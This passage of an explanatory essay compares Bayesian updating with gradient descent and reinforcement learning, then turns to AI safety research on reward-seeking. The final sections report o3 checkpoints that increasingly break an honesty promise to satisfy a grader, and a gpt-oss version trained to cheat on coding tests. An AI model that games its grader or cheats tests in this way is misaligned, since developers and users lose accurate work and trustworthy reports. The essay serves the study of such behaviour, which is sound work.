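Suppose predictor A gives rain a probability of 0.8 and has 1% of the weight, while B gives it 0.4 and has the other 99%. If it rains, Bayes' rule raises A's weight to 1.98%. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises it to only 1.02%.

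With two predictors, a gradient step changes the logarithm of their weight ratio by

2ηw(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)/p,

where w is the first predictor's weight. The table applies this to the earlier contest between a correct forecast of 0.7 and a rival forecast of 0.6. It shows how long the correct predictor takes on average to reach half the weight.

| Correct predictor's starting weight relative to its rival | Bayes' rule | Gradient descent, learning rate 1 |
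|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 320 rounds | 12,300 rounds |
| One millionth | 640 rounds | 12 million rounds |
| One billionth | 960 rounds | 12 billion rounds |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting weight under Bayes' rule, but under gradient descent it is roughly proportional to the rival's initial lead, so a good predictor that starts with very little weight may never matter in practice. The ln(1/w) regret bound also fails under gradient descent. In the first row, the gradient-trained mixture loses about 260 nats relative to the correct predictor before the two predictors have equal weight, while a Bayesian mixture loses at most 6.9.

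A larger learning rate does not solve the problem. The rate would have to be about 260 to match Bayes' rule at a starting weight of one thousandth. At that rate, a single occurrence of the event would shift the log ratio by 20 nats once the two predictors had equal weight.

### Updates that remove the extra factor

The factor comes from measuring steps by how far the scores move. A method called natural gradient descent measures them by how much the resulting probability distribution changes. For softmax weights this cancels wᵢ and leaves

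change in zᵢ = η(pᵢ/p − 1).

Exponentiated gradient descent reaches the same result by updating the weights directly. It multiplies each weight by e^(ηpᵢ/p), then rescales the weights to sum to one. With very small steps, both methods follow the replicator equation.

If the natural gradient step is applied to the weights instead of the scores, the match with betting becomes exact:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + ηwᵢ(pᵢ/p − 1) = wᵢ(1 − η + ηpᵢ/p).

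With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With a smaller η, it is the wealth update for bettors who stake a fraction η of the Kelly amount. A market of such bettors therefore performs natural gradient descent on its log loss, with learning rate η.

Daniel Hennes and colleagues proposed a similar change for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Their method, neural replicator dynamics, leaves the softmax out of the gradient calculation, so a rarely chosen action's score can change as fast as a common one's. Most large networks use neither this method nor the natural gradient, and are commonly trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. If each predictor had its own score, Adam would cancel much of the factor wᵢ, but also much of the information about the size of each predictor's advantage.

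### Predictors that change and share parts

In a real network, training also changes the predictors themselves. If predictor i has a parameter θ of its own, the gradient of the mixture's log probability with respect to θ is

(wᵢpᵢ/p) × (the gradient of ln pᵢ with respect to θ).

The first factor is the predictor's weight after a Bayesian update. A predictor with 90% of the weight before the update learns from each observation almost as fast as it would alone, while one with 0.1% learns about a thousand times more slowly unless it forecast the outcome much better than the mixture did. In market terms, wealthier predictors have more influence and also learn faster. A low-weight predictor can therefore fall behind even if it would have become the most accurate with equal training.

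Predictors can also share parameters, so training that improves one may improve or damage another. This cannot happen between hypotheses with fixed forecasts. For example, two strategies for translating French might share the parts of a network that recognise French verbs. Improving those parts helps both strategies, and neither has to lose mixture weight to the other.

It is less clear what the competitors in a network are. One possible answer is cognitive patterns, which a definition quoted in Betley (2026), *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, describes as computations within the AI that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how much those actions would have differed without it. One example is a computation that makes a robot grab whatever it classifies as trash. To show that two patterns compete under this definition, researchers would have to identify the computations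 and find out what the network does when one of them is missing, rather than only observe two kinds of behaviour.

### Learning within a prompt

A trained language model can often learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Some of the clearest comparisons between networks and Bayesian mixtures come from studies of this ability, called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) models a network's behaviour as a weighted blend of two predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the tasks seen in training and infers which one. The generalizing predictor assumes that it comes from the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from, so it can also handle new tasks.

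Suppose a network trains on sequences of tosses from just two coins, one with a 30% chance of heads and the other with 70%, and is then prompted with ten heads in a row. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the second coin, so it gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the next toss. A generalizing predictor with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives heads 11/12, or about 0.92. A network that outputs 0.81 behaves like an even blend of the two.

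In this account, Bayes' rule applies at two levels. Each predictor uses it to infer the task from the prompt, and the weights of the blend are posterior probabilities that change during training. The memorizing predictor fits the training data at least as well in the long run, because those data come from a limited set of tasks, but it has to store every task. If it starts with a weight e^(−50) times the generalizing predictor's and gains 0.001 nats per training sequence, it takes 50,000 sequences for the two weights to become equal. Until then, the network generalizes well to tasks that were not in its training data.

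Wurgaft and colleagues apply this approach to linear regression, classification and sequence modelling, where they can calculate both predictors' forecasts from formulas, without looking inside the network. This makes the blend easy to test, but it also means that a good fit is evidence about the network's behaviour, not about whether it contains competing subprocesses. The answer of 0.81 could come from two computations whose results the network averages, or from a single computation that never produces 0.70 or 0.92.

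In 2025, Aaditya Singh and colleagues examined the internals of small networks in which in-context learning appears during training and later gives way to a strategy that relies more on stored knowledge. They found that the two strategies compete but also share some circuits. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slow development of the strategy that eventually replaced it. This is much better evidence for competing subprocesses, but it also shows where the market analogy fails, because a bettor never needs a rival's help to become solvent.

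### How rewards change the odds of a strategy

Shalizi notes that the replicator equation also approximates many forms of reinforcement learning. If a system chooses strategy i with probability wᵢ and earns a reward rᵢ, gradient ascent on its average reward r̄ changes the strategy's softmax score by

ηwᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The factor wᵢ appears again, this time because a system that learns by trial and error gets rewards only for the strategies it tries, whereas a mixture can score every predictor after every outcome. If the system chooses a strategy once in a million attempts, it gets feedback on that strategy once in a million attempts. Changing the update rule can increase the effect of that feedback but can't make it arrive sooner.

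This factor also favours whichever of two equally good strategies was more common at the start. Suppose two strategies both earn a reward of 1 and begin with probabilities of 9% and 1%, while a third earns nothing and begins with 90%. Under the replicator equation, the first two keep their ratio of nine to one as the third disappears. Under gradient ascent in small steps, the ratio grows to about 240 to one by the time the third strategy falls to 1%, because the more common strategy is updated more.

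In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic uses a toy model to argue that a language model's dispositions before reinforcement learning can determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours the training amplifies. Geodesic calls this rich-get-richer dynamics. A Bayesian mixture also preserves a prior preference between predictors that perform equally well, but it doesn't amplify it.

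Shared parameters complicate the picture. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a test of computer code, decides the reward. It derives an equation for how training changes the probability of a trajectory, meaning one complete attempt at a problem. Leaving out noise and a correction factor, the change in the probability πᵢ of trajectory i is

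η · πᵢ · fᵢ, with fᵢ = Σ πⱼKᵢⱼAⱼ.

Here Aⱼ measures how much better trajectory j did than average, and Kᵢⱼ measures how much learning from j also changes i. The paper accurately calls the result "replicator-like", but fᵢ differs from a Bayesian likelihood because it depends on the probabilities of all the trajectories, and because the factors Kᵢⱼ change as the network learns.

If trajectories had nothing in common, only the term with j = i would remain, and a rare trajectory would grow slowly, as above. But a trajectory with a probability of one in a million may grow quickly without ever being tried if it shares most of its steps with successful trajectories that together make up 10% of attempts. Updates that reinforce those trajectories also raise its probability. Similarly, a good trajectory can lose probability because it resembles bad ones. In a Bayesian mixture, a predictor's weight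 never changes because of its resemblance to other predictors.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies training through a generalized Bayesian posterior over policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. The posterior gives more weight to policies with lower regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. The paper proves that the weight also depends on the learning coefficient, the substitute for half the parameter count introduced earlier, which is lower for simpler policies.

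In a posterior of this kind, the weight of a region of similar policies after n observations is roughly proportional to e^(−nR) · n^(−λ), where R is the policies' regret per observation and λ is their learning coefficient. Suppose a simple policy has a coefficient of 1, and a complex policy has a coefficient of 5 but 0.01 less regret. The simple policy has more weight until 0.01n exceeds 4 ln n, at about n = 3,230, and the complex one has more weight after that. Training should therefore proceed in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

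The paper tests this on an agent that moves around a grid. The agent's regret fell and its estimated learning coefficient rose in several abrupt steps, which fits the prediction. But the posterior is a distribution over whole policies, and the network runs only one of them at a time. The experiment supports the predicted order in which policies appear, but doesn't show that the later policy was already present as a losing competitor during the earlier stage.

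### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Researchers in AI safety have applied this reasoning to reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model thinks about how its work will be graded and acts on what it expects the grader to reward, which may differ from what its developers want. The simplest argument that training favours reward-seeking is that any pattern of thought correlated with high reward becomes more common. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and its average reward is 0.6 in those and 0.5 in the rest. Under the replicator equation with reward as fitness, the share rises to 0.1 × 0.6/0.51, or 11.8%, after one step. It would rise just as much if thinking about the grader didn't affect reward and only tended to accompany better work.

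The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when this should lead to a model that seeks reward habitually. In the toy model, every attempt either includes reasoning about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both kinds of skill improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage. With a single task, it takes over only if it works better at the start or improves faster.

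Adding tasks changes the result because lessons transfer between them. Suppose each task raises the tendency to think about reward by 0.01 units per step on that task and by 0.001 units on every other task. With 101 tasks, the tendency on each task rises by 0.11 units per step, compared with 0.01 if there were only one task. Skills specific to one task gain much less from the others. The post finds that even a very rare tendency toward reward-seeking can take over if training is varied enough. It also finds that the number of tasks needed, plotted against the tendency's initial probability on log-log axes, is nearly a straight line.

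The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that improving at a task never makes reward-seeking more effective at that task. Commenters added that the model leaves out the resources a network needs to maintain a skill, and that arithmetic transfers between tasks just as well as reward-seeking does. By the post's argument, varied training should therefore favour general strategies, of which reward-seeking is only one. The post proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set each strategy's advantages and measure how much learning transfers between tasks.

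*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of reasoning quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. However, a trait is a feature of a model's behaviour, so researchers can measure why it spreads even if the model has no separate subprocess for it, just as a breeder can select cows for milk yield without finding a gene for milk.

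### Measuring reward-seeking during training

A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that follows its grader behave identically whenever the developers and the grader want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish these models by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents state the reverse. Any resulting difference in behaviour shows whose preferences the model follows. The researchers use training documents rather than the prompt because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

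They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish some coding work. The table shows how often it did so, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
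|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also used neutral matters of style, such as whether to write double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, which should have widened every gap.

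The figures fit a model of two competing strategies, in which a share g of attempts follow the grader and the rest ignore the documents. The gap then equals g, so g rises from 0.16 to 0.78. If the strategies were two competing predictors, that rise would require one to gain 2.9 nats on the other. But the fit does not show that strategies are competing, because the model has two adjustable numbers, g and the rate of promise-breaking in the other attempts, and can match any such pair of percentages. A single process that gives more importance to the grader's wishes as training continues would produce the same table.

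Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends causally on beliefs about the grader, which is what they measure. This definition doesn't specify how many processes produce the behaviour, or distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that earns reward to protect some other goal, as the predictor that waits does. The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. On targeted evaluations, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39–42%. However, a model can write about its grader without acting on what it wrote, and its behaviour can depend on beliefs about the grader that it never mentions.

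The method also detected the effect of training a model to cheat. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to pass coding tests by cheating.

The increase may not be a general result of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results can be correct. The toy model could explain the difference if Olmo's training was less varied or if Olmo rarely thought about graders to begin with. But nobody has measured either quantity in both models, so the toy model could have explained the opposite result just as easily.
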